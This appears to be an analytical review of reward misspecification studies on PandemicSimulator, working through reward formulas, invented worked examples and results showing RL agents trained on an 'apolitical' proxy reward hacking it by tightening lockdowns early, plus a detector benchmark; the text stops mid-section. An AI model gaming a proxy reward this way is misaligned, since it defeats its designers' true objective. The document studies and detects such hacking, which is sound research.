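The oscillation looks like a flaw even by the designers' own formula. Alternating daily between stages 2 and 3 lowers the reward by about 0.07 a day, including the stability penalty, while staying at stage 3 lowers it by 0.065 and controls the virus better. If the agent did switch every day, it had not found the best policy for its reward, and the bonus for unpredictable choices may be part of the reason. The agent lost little reward because the oscillation was brief.

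The designers responded by letting the trained policy act less often, without retraining it. This limits how often the stage can change, and it would also suit real governments, which can't easily change the rules every day. However, it also makes the policy slower to respond. On a weekly schedule, the two decisions needed to move from stage 0 to stage 2 are seven days apart instead of one, so the move takes at least six days longer than on a daily schedule. Weekly decisions did just as well in the journal version, which suggests that, in this town, choosing a roughly suitable stage matters more than choosing the exact day.

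Kompella and colleagues interpret the pause before the school reopens as a way to control the second wave. The reward function offers a simpler explanation. Going from stage 2 to stage 1 lowers the daily penalty by only 0.023, but it more than doubles exposure in the places that are open, because masks and the 30 per cent cut in contacts end at the same time. Even an agent with no information about schools would have reason to delay that step. To test which explanation is right, someone would have to train an agent that could reopen the school separately from the other changes.

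The designers also tested the policy, without further training, in a town of 10,000 people and reported that the results "transfer well". They took this as a hint that agents could be trained quickly in small towns and then used in large cities. In the journal version, however, the larger town is the small one multiplied by ten, with 3,000 homes, ten schools and room for 100 critical cases. The overflow penalty also scales with capacity, so ten patients over capacity in the large town draw the same penalty as one in the small town. The test shows that the policy does not depend on the random ups and downs of a very small population. A city whose districts differ in age, density or contact patterns would be a harder test.

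### How much the comparison proves

The agent's higher total reward is unsurprising. The agent adjusted its policy to this formula over hundreds of simulated epidemics, while the designers fixed the three schedules in advance and picked the best of them by its death toll. The result confirms that training worked despite delayed effects and incomplete information, but it does not show that the formula describes a good lockdown.

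The lower death toll and infection peak are stronger evidence because the agent received no direct reward for either. In this simulator, pursuing the designers' reward also improved two outcomes that most people would care about. That may not hold with other weights, and Kompella and colleagues, like Capobianco and colleagues, report results for only one set.

An experiment on a simpler, compartmental model illustrates how much a reward's weights can matter. *Modeling and Optimization of Epidemiological Control Policies Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained one agent with balanced weights, and its economic results were similar to those of permanent social distancing. A second agent, whose reward favoured the economy, settled into cycles of 10 days of lockdown and 20 days without restrictions, and its economic results were only slightly worse than with no restrictions. Scores from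 differently weighted rewards are not on the same scale, so the second agent's higher peak reward may only mean that its formula gave higher scores for the same outcomes, though the paper treats it as a sign that the agent learned more efficiently.

The gradual schedule is also a weak baseline. Its penalty for restrictions and stage changes is about the same as for holding stage 2 for all 120 days, and most of that penalty comes from a month of full lockdown that begins when only ten people are infected. The designers simulated constant stages but did not plot them beside the learned policy. They also did not try a simple rule based on hospital occupancy, such as raising the stage when eight beds are full and lowering it when three are. Some of the learned policy's advantage may come just from responding to the state of the outbreak, which does not require machine learning.

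Such a rule might not have done well. *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared a trained agent with a simple on/off rule in a model with 2,000 intensive-care beds and an operating threshold of 1,400. When each infected person passed the virus to 1.7 others during open periods, the on/off rule let demand reach 176 per cent of capacity. Patients need intensive care long after they are infected, so a rule that imposes a lockdown only once beds fill acts too late. A learned policy can allow for this delay, and comparing it with a well-tuned reactive rule would have shown how much this helps in PandemicSimulator.

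In their conclusion, Capobianco and colleagues claim that learned policies also outperform policies "representative of those used in the real world", but their results do not include that comparison. They plot the learned policy only against the gradual schedule, and compare the Swedish and Italian schedules only with each other. In Sony AI's account of the project, Peter Stone makes the more modest claim that the learned policy beats "a range of reasonable baselines within this simulator".

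The thirty random seeds vary the course of the epidemic, but they do not test whether a second agent, trained from scratch, would behave the same way. All thirty epidemics also follow the rules under which the agent trained. If masks worked half as well as the designers assumed, the agent's preference for the middle stages could be a mistake, and none of the thirty runs would show it.

The designers acknowledged much of this. In their ethics statement, which is almost identical in both versions, they warn that the simulator's many free parameters can dramatically change its behaviour. They add that policymakers would have to replace the five stages with measures available to them and understand the model's assumptions before drawing conclusions from it. They also call the choice of restrictions a "highly polarizing issue" with political implications, but the reward formula leaves those implications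 out. A day at stage 4 lowers the reward by 0.1 whether the hospital is overflowing or nobody in town is ill. Pan and colleagues changed this when they added a political cost.

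## The true reward, the political cost and the two proxies

Pan and colleagues describe their true reward in words, as a balance of economic, health and political cost, without printing a formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do print one in their 2026 paper on building rewards without running the simulator, and they attribute it to Pan and colleagues. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for one day is

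r = −10 × c − 10 × u × p² − 0.1 × s^1.5 / 4^1.5 − 0.02 × |s − s′|

The health cost comes first, with c standing for the share of residents who are critical cases that day. In the political cost, u is 1 if the agent raises the stage that day and 0 if it does not, while p measures how small the outbreak looked the day before:

p = max(0.005 − ρ, 0) / 0.005

Here ρ is the share of residents who were infected, critically ill or dead on the previous day. The last two terms are the stage cost and the stability penalty, where s is today's stage and s′ is yesterday's. Both terms are the same as in the designers' reward.

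Liu and colleagues give weights for the same environment of 10 for infection, 10 for political cost, 0.1 for the stage and 0.01 for smooth changes. These match the formula except for the last, the stability penalty, which is 0.02 in the formula. The 0.02 has somewhat better support because Kompella and colleagues used it in the original reward.

The choice of weight hardly affects the total, since the penalty for going from stage 0 to stage 4 and back is 0.16 with a weight of 0.02 and 0.08 with a weight of 0.01. But at 0.01, dropping from stage 4 to stage 3 for a single day adds a penalty of 0.02 and avoids one of 0.035, so the agent gains by relaxing for a day whenever infections allow it. The designers' weight of 0.02 prevents this by raising the added penalty to 0.04. The calculations below use 0.02.

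### How the political cost works

The political cost applies only on days when the agent raises the stage and fewer than 0.5 per cent of residents were infected, critically ill or dead the day before. In the standard town of 1,000, that is fewer than five people. The table shows the penalty for raising the stage by one in a town of that size, and how much time at stage 4, or how much critical illness, would incur the same penalty.

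| People counted the day before | Political cost of one increase | Equivalent days at stage 4 | Equivalent patient-days of critical illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 64 | 640 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 36 | 360 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These penalties are very large. An epidemic that infects the whole town produces roughly 550 patient-days of critical illness, so a single increase with nobody counted as ill carries a penalty almost twice as large as the one for the health damage from the entire epidemic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model write plain-language descriptions from the formula, and one of them gives the same equivalence, that one full unit of political penalty is as bad as every resident being critically ill for a day.

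Going from stage 0 to stage 4 takes four increases, so it can incur the political cost four times. If nobody is counted throughout, the total would be 40. The median true-reward scores that Laidlaw and colleagues report for this environment range from −2.65 to −29.57. Three increases with nobody counted would total 30, which could account for that whole range.

Pan and colleagues justify the political cost by suggesting that restrictions without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest. This suggests a penalty for *having* strict rules while few people are ill, but the formula penalises only *tightening* them. An agent that raises the stage once five people are ill can keep the town at stage 4 for months after the last patient recovers without incurring any political cost. It incurs only the ordinary stage cost of 0.1 a day, as it would under the designers' reward. If the public objects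 to pointless restrictions, it would probably object to these too.

Dead residents also stay in the count permanently, so after five deaths ρ can never fall below the threshold again. From then on, the agent can tighten restrictions at no political cost, even if nobody in the town is infected. The formula therefore models political cost much better at the start of a first wave than between waves.

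The formula also doesn't specify whether ρ uses true infections or test results. Test results make more sense, since the public can't react to undetected infections. They also fit better with the designers' rule that the government can't act until at least five residents are infected. If Pan and colleagues kept that rule, and ρ counted true infections in a town of 1,000, the first increase in restrictions would usually come too late to incur any political cost. Their agents did incur it, so either ρ comes from tests, which understate the outbreak, or Pan and colleagues changed the rule or the size of the town.

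### Infections, critical cases or overflow

The sources describe the health term differently. Pan and colleagues write in one passage that the proxy combines the number of infections with the severity of social distancing, but in another they use intensive-care bed occupancy to represent public health. Liu and colleagues label the term "infection". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define it as the fraction of residents who are critical cases, although their summary of the environment also mentions infection rates.

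Critical cases are the most likely answer, because they match the only printed formula and the references to intensive care. "Infection" could easily be shorthand for them, since the simulator treats critical illness as one state of an infection.

The size of the weight also supports this. If the weight of 10 applied to everyone infected, each day of one resident's infection would add a penalty of 0.01. In an unrestricted epidemic, each of the 1,000 residents is contagious for about six days, so the total penalty would be about 60. Keeping the town at stage 4 for 120 days adds a penalty of only 12. Even permanent lockdown would therefore score far better than letting the virus spread, and an agent with that reward would have little to balance.

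If the weight applies to critical cases, the same epidemic has a health penalty of about 5.5, or less if patients without a bed die quickly. This lies between the penalties for holding stage 2 (4.2) and stage 3 (7.8) for 120 days. The agent then faces a real choice about how much restriction is worthwhile, which fits Pan and colleagues' description of a reward that balances health against the economy.

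None of these sources describes a penalty for exceeding hospital capacity. The language model's descriptions of the reward mention keeping the health system from being overwhelmed, but the formula does not include capacity. The eleventh patient in a ten-bed hospital therefore adds the same penalty as the first, 0.01 a day.

### What each proxy changes

Pan and colleagues built two proxies for this environment. This section calls them the *misweighted proxy*, which gives too little weight to health, and the *apolitical proxy*, which leaves out the political cost.

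The paper defines misweighting as a case where the proxy and the true reward contain the same considerations but differ on how important each one is. The misweighted proxy therefore still includes the political cost, but gives health less weight. The paper does not state the reduced health weight, so the value of 5 used here is invented. If the weight fell from 10 to 5, a day at stage 4 would count as much as twenty critical cases instead of ten. A lockdown with a total political cost of 0.77 would then have to prevent about 153 patient-days of critical illness to be worthwhile, compared with 77 under the true reward. An agent trained on this proxy would reject a lockdown that prevented 100 patient-days, even though it would be worthwhile under the true reward.

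For the apolitical proxy, the formula is the true reward with one term removed:

r = −10 × c − 0.1 × s^1.5 / 4^1.5 − 0.02 × |s − s′|

The apolitical proxy keeps the stability penalty, so it still discourages tightening to some extent. Pan and colleagues mention only infections and social distancing when they describe the proxy, but Liu and colleagues list smooth changes among its terms and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues include them in the formula. The proxy subtracts 0.02 for each increase or decrease in restrictions, whether the hospital is full or nobody is ill. The true reward subtracts 10.02 for an increase when nobody is counted as ill, about 500 times as much.

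Much of this proxy comes from the designers' reward, which also had no political term. The table compares the three formulas for a town with 1,000 residents and 10 hospital beds.

| | Designers' reward | Apolitical proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health cost per day | 0.04 for each critical case above ten | 0.01 for each critical case | 0.01 for each critical case |
| Stage cost per day | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
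| Stability penalty per change of stage | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Political cost per increase | None | None | 0 to 10 |

Kompella and colleagues are experts who were trying to write a good objective when they proposed the designers' reward, and they left out political cost. The apolitical proxy is therefore a realistic example of an incomplete reward.

The health terms differ, however, which affects when an agent should act. The proxy penalises illness more heavily than the designers' reward does when there are up to 13 critical cases, and less heavily when there are 14 or more. The designers' reward mainly favours flattening the epidemic, since patients who fit into the ten beds incur no penalty. Under the proxy, the critical cases of an unrestricted epidemic incur a penalty of about 5.5 however they are spread over time, so the agent gains by preventing infections altogether.

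Infections are easiest to prevent when there are few of them, so the apolitical proxy gives the agent a stronger incentive to tighten restrictions early than the designers' reward does, because the designers' reward includes a political cost that penalises early tightening. The behaviour of an agent trained on the proxy is therefore only indirect evidence of what the designers' reward would produce.

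### A ten-day lockdown, day by day

This example compares two lockdowns in a town of 1,000 to show how much the rewards can differ. In both, the agent raises the stage from 0 to 4 over four days, holds it there until day 7, and lowers it by one stage a day until it reaches stage 1 on day 10. The stage cost and stability penalty for each lockdown total 0.766 over the ten days.

The early lockdown begins when tests have found only two infected residents and nobody is critically ill. The late lockdown begins when dozens of people have tested positive and two are critically ill, with one more critical case each day. These numbers are invented, but the steady rise in critical cases during the late lockdown is plausible because of the delay between infection and hospital admission.

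| Day | Stage | Early: people counted the day before | Early: proxy | Early: true reward | Late: critical cases | Late: proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.033 | −3.633 | 2 | −0.053 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.055 | −3.655 | 3 | −0.085 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.085 | −1.685 | 4 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.120 | −0.520 | 5 | −0.170 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 6 | −0.160 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 7 | −0.170 |
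| 7 | 4 | 6 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 8 | −0.180 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | −0.085 | −0.085 | 9 | −0.175 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | −0.055 | −0.055 | 10 | −0.155 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | −0.033 | −0.033 | 11 | −0.143 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.77** | **−9.97** | | **−1.42** |

The apolitical proxy scores the early lockdown 0.65 higher than the late one, which is the penalty for the late lockdown's critical cases. The true reward scores the late lockdown about 8.6 higher. If these scores were averages for two learned policies, the two rewards would meet Skalse and colleagues' condition for a hackable pair.

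The proxy and the true reward differ only on the first four days, when the early lockdown incurs political costs of 3.6, 3.6, 1.6 and 0.4, a total of 9.2. The late lockdown never incurs a political cost, so its two scores are the same every day.

With an invented health weight of 5, the misweighted proxy would give the early lockdown −9.97 and the late one −1.09. It ranks the late lockdown higher, as the true reward does, because it still includes the political cost. The designers' reward would give the early lockdown −0.77 and the late one −0.81. These two scores are close because the late lockdown exceeds hospital capacity by only one patient on one day.

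The main advantage of acting early is that fewer people become critically ill in the following weeks, and ten days are too short to show this. Over a full episode, the early lockdown's advantage in proxy score could therefore be even larger. It would still score worse under the true reward, because it would have to prevent 920 patient-days of critical illness to make up for a political cost of 9.2, and an unrestricted epidemic causes only about 550.

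The best policy for the true reward may look much like an early lockdown delayed by a few days, because the agent does not have to wait until dozens of people are ill. In the example, the count reaches five by day 5, even with restrictions in place. An agent that waited four days and then followed the same schedule would incur no political cost.

### Do the labels fit?

Pan and colleagues classify the apolitical proxy as an *ontological misspecification*, meaning that the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept. Their example is traffic congestion, which a designer might measure by average commuting time or by average speed.

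The apolitical proxy fits this definition poorly because it leaves out political cost instead of replacing it with another quantity, as when speed replaces commuting time. It also doesn't fit the remaining category, *scope misspecification*, in which the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

A looser reading makes the label "ontological" defensible. If the shared concept is a broad one, such as a good response to the epidemic, then the true reward measures it by health, the economy and politics, while the proxy uses only health and the economy. Pan and colleagues seem to apply the label this way, so in practice it seems to mean that the two rewards have different lists of terms. Of the four proxies they call ontological, the one in the traffic simulator uses speed instead of commuting time, the one in a simulator of diabetes care uses health risk instead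 of the cost of treatment, the one for an Atari game adds a penalty for shooting, and the lockdown proxy removes the political term.

On that reading, ontological proxies are close to misweighted ones, because leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the correct political weight of 10 were gradually lowered, the proxy would count as misweighted until the weight reached zero, when it would become ontological. But the agent's incentives need not change at that point. In the ten-day example, the ranking of the two lockdowns reverses when the political weight falls below about 0.7. A proxy with a weight of 1, a tenth of the correct value, would still rank the late lockdown higher, while one with a weight of 0.5 would wrongly rank it lower, as the apolitical proxy does.

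Replacing a term in the reward has different effects from omitting one. When speed replaces commuting time, the two rewards can differ on any day and in either direction. When the proxy only omits a penalty, the true reward can never be higher than the proxy, and the two differ only when the agent does what the penalty covers. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' statement that the proxy omits the political cost of "certain decisions".

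This makes the flaw hard to notice in ordinary data. Suppose the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy never tightens restrictions while fewer than five people are counted as ill. The apolitical proxy and the true reward would then agree every day, and their correlation would be perfect. Someone who checked the proxy against the record of such a government would find nothing wrong. But anyone who already suspected the omission would only need to look at the days when the agent raised the stage.

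### The same formula as a goal

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method is meant to recover two "ground-truth" rewards for the town. One is the true reward. The other is the same formula without the political cost, so it is identical to the apolitical proxy, although they do not call it a proxy.

The formula only partly supports the paper's summary of this second reward as favouring strict, steady restrictions even at low infection rates. It does favour steadiness, but every stage above 0 lowers the score, so a town without infections scores best with no restrictions. Accordingly, the language model's description of this reward includes the goal of keeping society as open as possible. The summary may refer to the early tightening that the formula permits, but that tightening is a side effect of trying to prevent critical cases with little penalty from restrictions, and the reward does not favour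 strictness itself.

If the apolitical formula is a proxy for a fuller objective, the early lockdown in the example is a failure, with a true reward of −9.97. If the formula is the goal itself and measures what people want, the same ten days score −0.77, which is better than the late alternative.

The 2026 experiments also suggest that the political cost is hard to convey. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 rollouts by the recovered reward and by the ground-truth reward, then compared the two orders. A score of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. When their method learned from 2,000 preferences simulated from the ground truth, it scored 0.94 for the reward without political cost and 0.73 for the reward with it. When a language model, Gemini 3, supplied the preferences after reading a detailed description of the reward, the scores fell to 0.71 and 0.32.

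The description may explain part of that last gap. It specifies a political penalty when restrictions increase while the infection rate is "negligible or very low", but it omits the threshold of 0.5 per cent. With that threshold, raising the stage in a town of 1,000 incurs a penalty of 3.6 when two people are counted as ill and no penalty when five are. A reader who took "very low" to mean below 2 per cent would penalise increases with up to 19 people counted as ill, most of which incur no political penalty under the true reward.

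## What policies trained on the proxies did

Pan and colleagues trained agents on each of the two proxies and scored them on the true reward. They repeated this with neural networks of increasing size to make the agents more capable. Under the misweighted proxy, which gives health too little weight, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. Under the apolitical proxy, which leaves out the political cost, larger networks earned more proxy reward, but their true reward fell suddenly.

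### Networks of increasing size

The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that runs the current policy, shifts it towards actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change it. Unlike the soft actor-critic algorithm used by the simulator's designers, PPO requires fresh rollouts after every update. Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the actor and critic networks together. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

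The paper plots the scores but does not list them. It describes one lockdown network, which has two hidden layers of 16 units, as a small-to-medium model that behaves acceptably, so the sudden fall presumably happens above that size. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report 312 inputs for their version of the environment. With that many inputs, the 16-unit network would have about 5,300 parameters, and their own lockdown policy, which has two layers of 128 units, would have about 57,000.

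Pan and colleagues call a sudden fall in true reward a *phase transition* if the agent's behaviour also changes qualitatively. The table groups all nine of their proxies, including those for traffic, diabetes care and an Atari game.

| Type of proxy | Number tried | True reward fell as networks grew | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

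The two lockdown proxies fit this pattern. The misweighted one did no visible damage, while the apolitical one, which the paper classes as ontological, led to a phase transition. Nine proxies are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer than missing terms, especially since four of them come from the traffic simulator.

### Why too little weight on health did no visible damage

"No misalignment" here means only that the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. An agent trained on the misweighted proxy may still do worse than one trained on the true reward.

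The formula for the true reward may explain why the damage stayed small. The misweighted proxy still includes the political penalty, so it discourages the mistake that loses the most reward, tightening restrictions when almost nobody is ill. It can mislead the agent only about how much restriction a given amount of illness justifies, and the loss from that error is limited. Even an agent that ignored illness completely and never left stage 0 would score about −5.5, the health penalty for an unrestricted epidemic. By contrast, a single climb from stage 0 to stage 4 with nobody counted as ill incurs 40 in political penalties alone.

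Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method of repairing rewards on a more extreme proxy, which cuts the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth of its true value. The total penalty for an unrestricted epidemic is then less than 0.3, about the same as for three days at stage 4, so the agent has almost no reason to restrict anything. If it learned to do nothing, it would again score about −5.5 on the true reward. That is below what an agent can achieve but far above the worst result in this environment.

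The finding also depends on how the experimenters make an agent more capable. Pan and colleagues list a proxy for the Atari game that gives too little weight to smooth movement among those that caused no misalignment. Yet when they trained an agent on a proxy of this kind for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. They do not report the same test for the lockdown agent, so longer training on the misweighted proxy might also have revealed a problem.

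### Earlier restrictions and lower average costs

Pan and colleagues compare the larger and smaller networks trained with the apolitical proxy. The larger network reached its strictest stage much sooner, while hospital use was still low, and then kept both hospital use and the average stage low. It therefore did better on health and the economy, and lost true reward only through the political cost.

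Acting early can reduce both the number of patients and the days of restrictions, because infections multiply. If an outbreak doubles every five days, an agent that waits ten days faces four times as many infected residents. If restrictions then halve the number every five days, the agent needs ten extra days of restrictions to return to the number it could have started with. The proxy penalises both the additional patients and the additional days.

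Pan and colleagues do not explain why only a larger network found this policy. Acting early means responding to a handful of positive tests, a much weaker signal than a filling hospital, and a larger actor may be better at detecting it. Or a larger critic may better estimate costs several weeks away. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the actor and critic always grew together.

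The abruptness of the change is also debatable. In the traffic simulator, small networks let cars merge onto a highway, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp so that cars already on the highway could keep their speed. Those behaviors are clearly different. In the lockdown case, both networks tightened restrictions, but one did so earlier.

Because of the political cost, a small difference in timing can change the score a lot. In the ten-day example above, starting the same sequence of stages four days later would have avoided a penalty of 9.2. Policies could therefore change gradually as networks grow, and true reward could still fall sharply once they start tightening restrictions with fewer than five people counted as ill.

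There is some evidence against this gradual account. Pan and colleagues write that the proxy reward rises rapidly at the phase transitions while the true reward drops. The apolitical proxy has no political term, so the shape of that term cannot explain a jump in the proxy. If the jump is as clear in the lockdown plots as in the general description, the larger networks did find a distinctly better way to control the epidemic.

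### More testing, slightly less true reward

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks do not always make more capable agents. For the lockdown agent, they tried one other measure of capability, the quality of its information. They raised the share of residents whom the simulator tests at random each day and trained agents on the apolitical proxy. The proxy reward showed no clear change, and the true reward fell slightly.

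This is weaker evidence than the network-size experiment. If better information had made the agent more capable at the task it was trained on, the proxy reward should have risen. Extra testing should have raised it anyway by keeping more contagious people at home. The flat proxy reward is therefore hard to explain, unless the agents were already close to the best possible score or noise between runs hid the gain.

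The fall in true reward is consistent with earlier tightening. An agent that detects an outbreak sooner can tighten restrictions sooner, when the political cost is higher. The strength of this effect depends on whether that cost uses true infections or test results, which is unclear from the published formula. If it uses test results, extra testing also reveals the outbreak sooner, which lowers the penalty for tightening on any given day. The agent would then lose true reward only if it moved its restrictions forward by more days than testing moved forward the outbreak's detection.

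### High correlation, low true reward

Pan and colleagues used the Pearson correlation to test whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy is a very poor match for the true reward. This correlation is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in proportion as the other rises. For each network size, they took one version of the agent from the first 1 per cent of training and the version with the highest proxy reward. They ran each version for 30 rollouts and correlated the proxy reward with the true reward.

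Across the four environments, only the proxy that rewards average speed in merging traffic correlated negatively with the true reward. The others, including the apolitical lockdown proxy, correlated positively. Their correlations were generally lower after training than before, but still high. Pairs of rewards that correlated very strongly did not lead to hacking, and the negatively correlated pair led to the most hacking.

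A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards across rollouts is weak evidence about the level of the true reward. Suppose a trained agent always tightens restrictions early and incurs a political cost of 9.2 every time. Its true reward is then exactly 9.2 below its proxy reward in all 30 rollouts. Both rewards vary together because some epidemics are worse than others by chance, so their correlation is 1.

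Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two rewards at individual steps instead of over whole rollouts. They found that the positive correlation under their base policy broke down once an agent had optimised the proxy. This does not contradict the 2022 result, since the same policy could show a perfect correlation between rollouts and a negative one between days. In the ten-day example, the early lockdown's daily proxy and true rewards have a correlation of about −0.5, because the days with the highest political cost are also days at low stages, which earn high proxy rewards.

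### Scores from later studies

Laidlaw and colleagues give the clearest numbers for a policy trained on the unmodified apolitical proxy. For each method, they trained five agents with different random seeds and reported the median true reward. The base policy in the table imitates a mixture of strategies that governments used during the pandemic.

| Policy | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
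|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | 0.83 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best of six penalties for departing from the base policy | −10.24 | 0.54 |
| Base policy | −12.26 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the unmodified proxy | −29.57 | 6.86 |

Training on the proxy thus produced a far worse result than imitating governments. But the base policy is a low standard, because doing nothing would score about −5.5 by the estimate above, a loss less than half the base policy's. If each of the 192 steps in an episode is a day, keeping the town at stage 3 throughout would lower the score by about 12.5, so long periods of restrictions could account for nearly all of the base policy's low score.

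Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same base policy but gave their agents less training (100 rounds of 3,840 steps, or about 2,000 simulated epidemics). They report that optimising the unrepaired proxy still consistently led to reward hacking. Their main plots use a scale on which the base policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. On that scale, the median score of the proxy-trained policies from Laidlaw and colleagues would be about −1.8. The plots cut off everything below −1, so they understate how badly such a policy does.

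Liu and colleagues report no comparable figure in their main results, which compare their worst-case training with the earlier penalty method rather than with plain proxy training.

These studies found the failure repeatedly, but they are not independent tests of a general rule because they all use the same simulator and omit the same term from the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also built largely on Laidlaw and colleagues' code. A town with different stages, or a planner who could close schools separately, might produce a different failure or none.

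The spread between seeds also matters for the 2022 results. Pan and colleagues do not state how many agents they trained at each network size. For their collection of test policies, they averaged each lockdown policy's true reward over 32 rollouts. This average measures a finished policy well, but it cannot show whether a second training run would produce a similar one. If training runs varied as much as they did for Laidlaw and colleagues, two agents trained the same way would differ by nearly eight points on average. A drop between two neighbouring network sizes could then be due to chance.

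A single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the whole result. The collection contains 13 lockdown policies trained on the apolitical proxy, and one author labelled six of them problematic because their true reward was low compared with the others. The evidence that larger networks often end up with low true reward is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size at which this begins.

### Early restrictions or persistent ones?

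Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the proxy-trained policy keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low, which sounds like a town staying locked down for no reason. The 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues instead describes a policy that tightens restrictions early and has a low average stage.

The two descriptions may still refer to the same behaviour. Pan and colleagues also write, in the caption to their plot of the larger network, that restrictions are high while signs of infection such as hospital use are low. They mean the point when the policy reaches its strictest stage. A successful early lockdown always includes such a period, partly because the restrictions keep infections down. Someone summarising that caption in one line could easily arrive at the 2025 wording.

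If the 2025 wording is meant literally, however, it describes behaviour that the proxy discourages. Each day at stage 4 lowers the proxy reward by 0.1, so 192 days would lower it by 19.2. A much better score is possible, since the agent trained on the true reward had a median true reward of −2.65, and its proxy reward can only be equal or higher. An agent that stayed at stage 4 throughout would have failed to optimise the proxy, and its low true reward would suggest poor training more than reward hacking.

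Both behaviours can produce a score of −29.57, so the score does not show which one occurred. An agent that climbs to stage 4, as in the early lockdown of the ten-day example, and never comes down would incur a political cost of 9.2, stage costs of about 19 and a small stability penalty, for a total of roughly −28. If the agent instead does at least as well on the proxy as the agent trained on the true reward, at least 26.9 points of its loss must be political cost. Each increase in stage adds at most 10 points, so the agent must have raised the stage at least three times while fewer than five residents in a town of 1,000 counted as ill. It could have done so in a single climb at the start, or by loosening and tightening again several times.

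The proxy scores of these policies would distinguish the two cases, since the first policy would score about −19 on the proxy and the second −2.65 or better. Laidlaw and colleagues list only the true reward in their tables, but they write that the hacking policies in their environments usually reached situations with high proxy reward and low true reward, which fits the second case much better.

The literal reading may still be right, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started the lockdown agent from the base policy's weights rather than random ones. If government strategies involved long restrictions, an agent trained only briefly might have kept some of that tendency. The 2025 description is most likely a loose summary of early tightening, but confirming this would require plotting the later policies' stages and infections day by day.

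Hospital use is also a poor guide to whether a policy acted too early by the standard of the true reward. Admissions lag behind infections, so dozens of residents may be ill while every bed is empty. A policy that tightened restrictions then would look premature in a plot of hospital use but would incur no political cost. The fall in the true reward, not the empty hospital, shows that the larger networks acted before the fifth case.

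### Does it count as reward hacking?

The larger network's policy gets a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the smaller network's, which meets the condition that Skalse and colleagues set in 2022.

The experiment on testing rates does not meet this criterion on its own, because the proxy reward did not clearly rise. The table of scores above does not meet it either, because it lists only true rewards.

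The comparison also shows that ordinary training can reach such harmful policies, which the theorem of Skalse and colleagues left open. But their definition does not depend on the size of the loss, so a larger network that lost 0.01 points of true reward would meet it just as one that lost 20 points would.

Laidlaw and colleagues' proxy-trained agents also meet the researchers' stricter test, which compares the learned policy with the base policy. The proxy and true rewards correlate positively under the base policy, and the learned policy's true reward of −29.57 is well below the base policy's −12.26. The difference of 17.3 is about two and a half times the standard deviation across seeds.

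The larger networks from 2022 are harder to classify in this way because Pan and colleagues compared them with smaller networks, not with a base policy. A larger network could earn several points less true reward than a smaller one and still do better than the base policy, which imitates governments. It would then meet the condition of Skalse and colleagues without counting as hacking under the later definition. Such cases are more likely because the base policy performs poorly. An agent that scored −11 would not count as hacking even though, by the estimate above, it did worse than an agent that never imposed any restrictions.

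The result also depends on the weight of the political term in the true reward. If that weight had been 3.5 instead of 10, the same behaviour would have scored about −12.1, slightly better than the base policy, and would no longer have counted as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. This assumes that the proxy-trained agent scores −2.65 on the proxy, that the rest of its loss comes from the political term, and that the base policy loses nothing on that term.

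## Detecting a bad lockdown policy without the true reward

Pan and colleagues found that their larger networks had gone wrong by scoring them on the true reward. A town that trained its agent on the apolitical proxy would see only the proxy reward, which improved. For such cases, Pan and colleagues proposed Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector must pick out bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each unknown policy with a *trusted policy* that people have already checked and found acceptable.

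In the lockdown part of the benchmark, the trusted policy is a small network, and the unknown policies are the 13 trained on the apolitical proxy. One author labelled six of the 13 problematic because their true reward was low. The labels therefore depend on the true reward, which the detector can't access. The comparison covers 32 rollouts of 200 steps, or 6,400 days per policy if each step is a day.

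### Disagreement on a single day

A learned policy gives each of its three actions a probability. The detectors feed both policies the same observation and measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose only a few residents have tested positive. The trusted policy would probably keep the current stage, while the unknown one would probably raise it. These numbers are invented:

| | Raise | Lower | Keep |
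|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, P | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Unknown policy, Q | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two, M | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far each policy is from their average:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

For the trusted policy, the sum is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 × log₂(1) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.45), or −0.217 + 0 + 0.664 = 0.447. The unknown policy has the same probabilities with "raise" and "keep" swapped, so its sum and the divergence are also 0.447.

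The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the probabilities:

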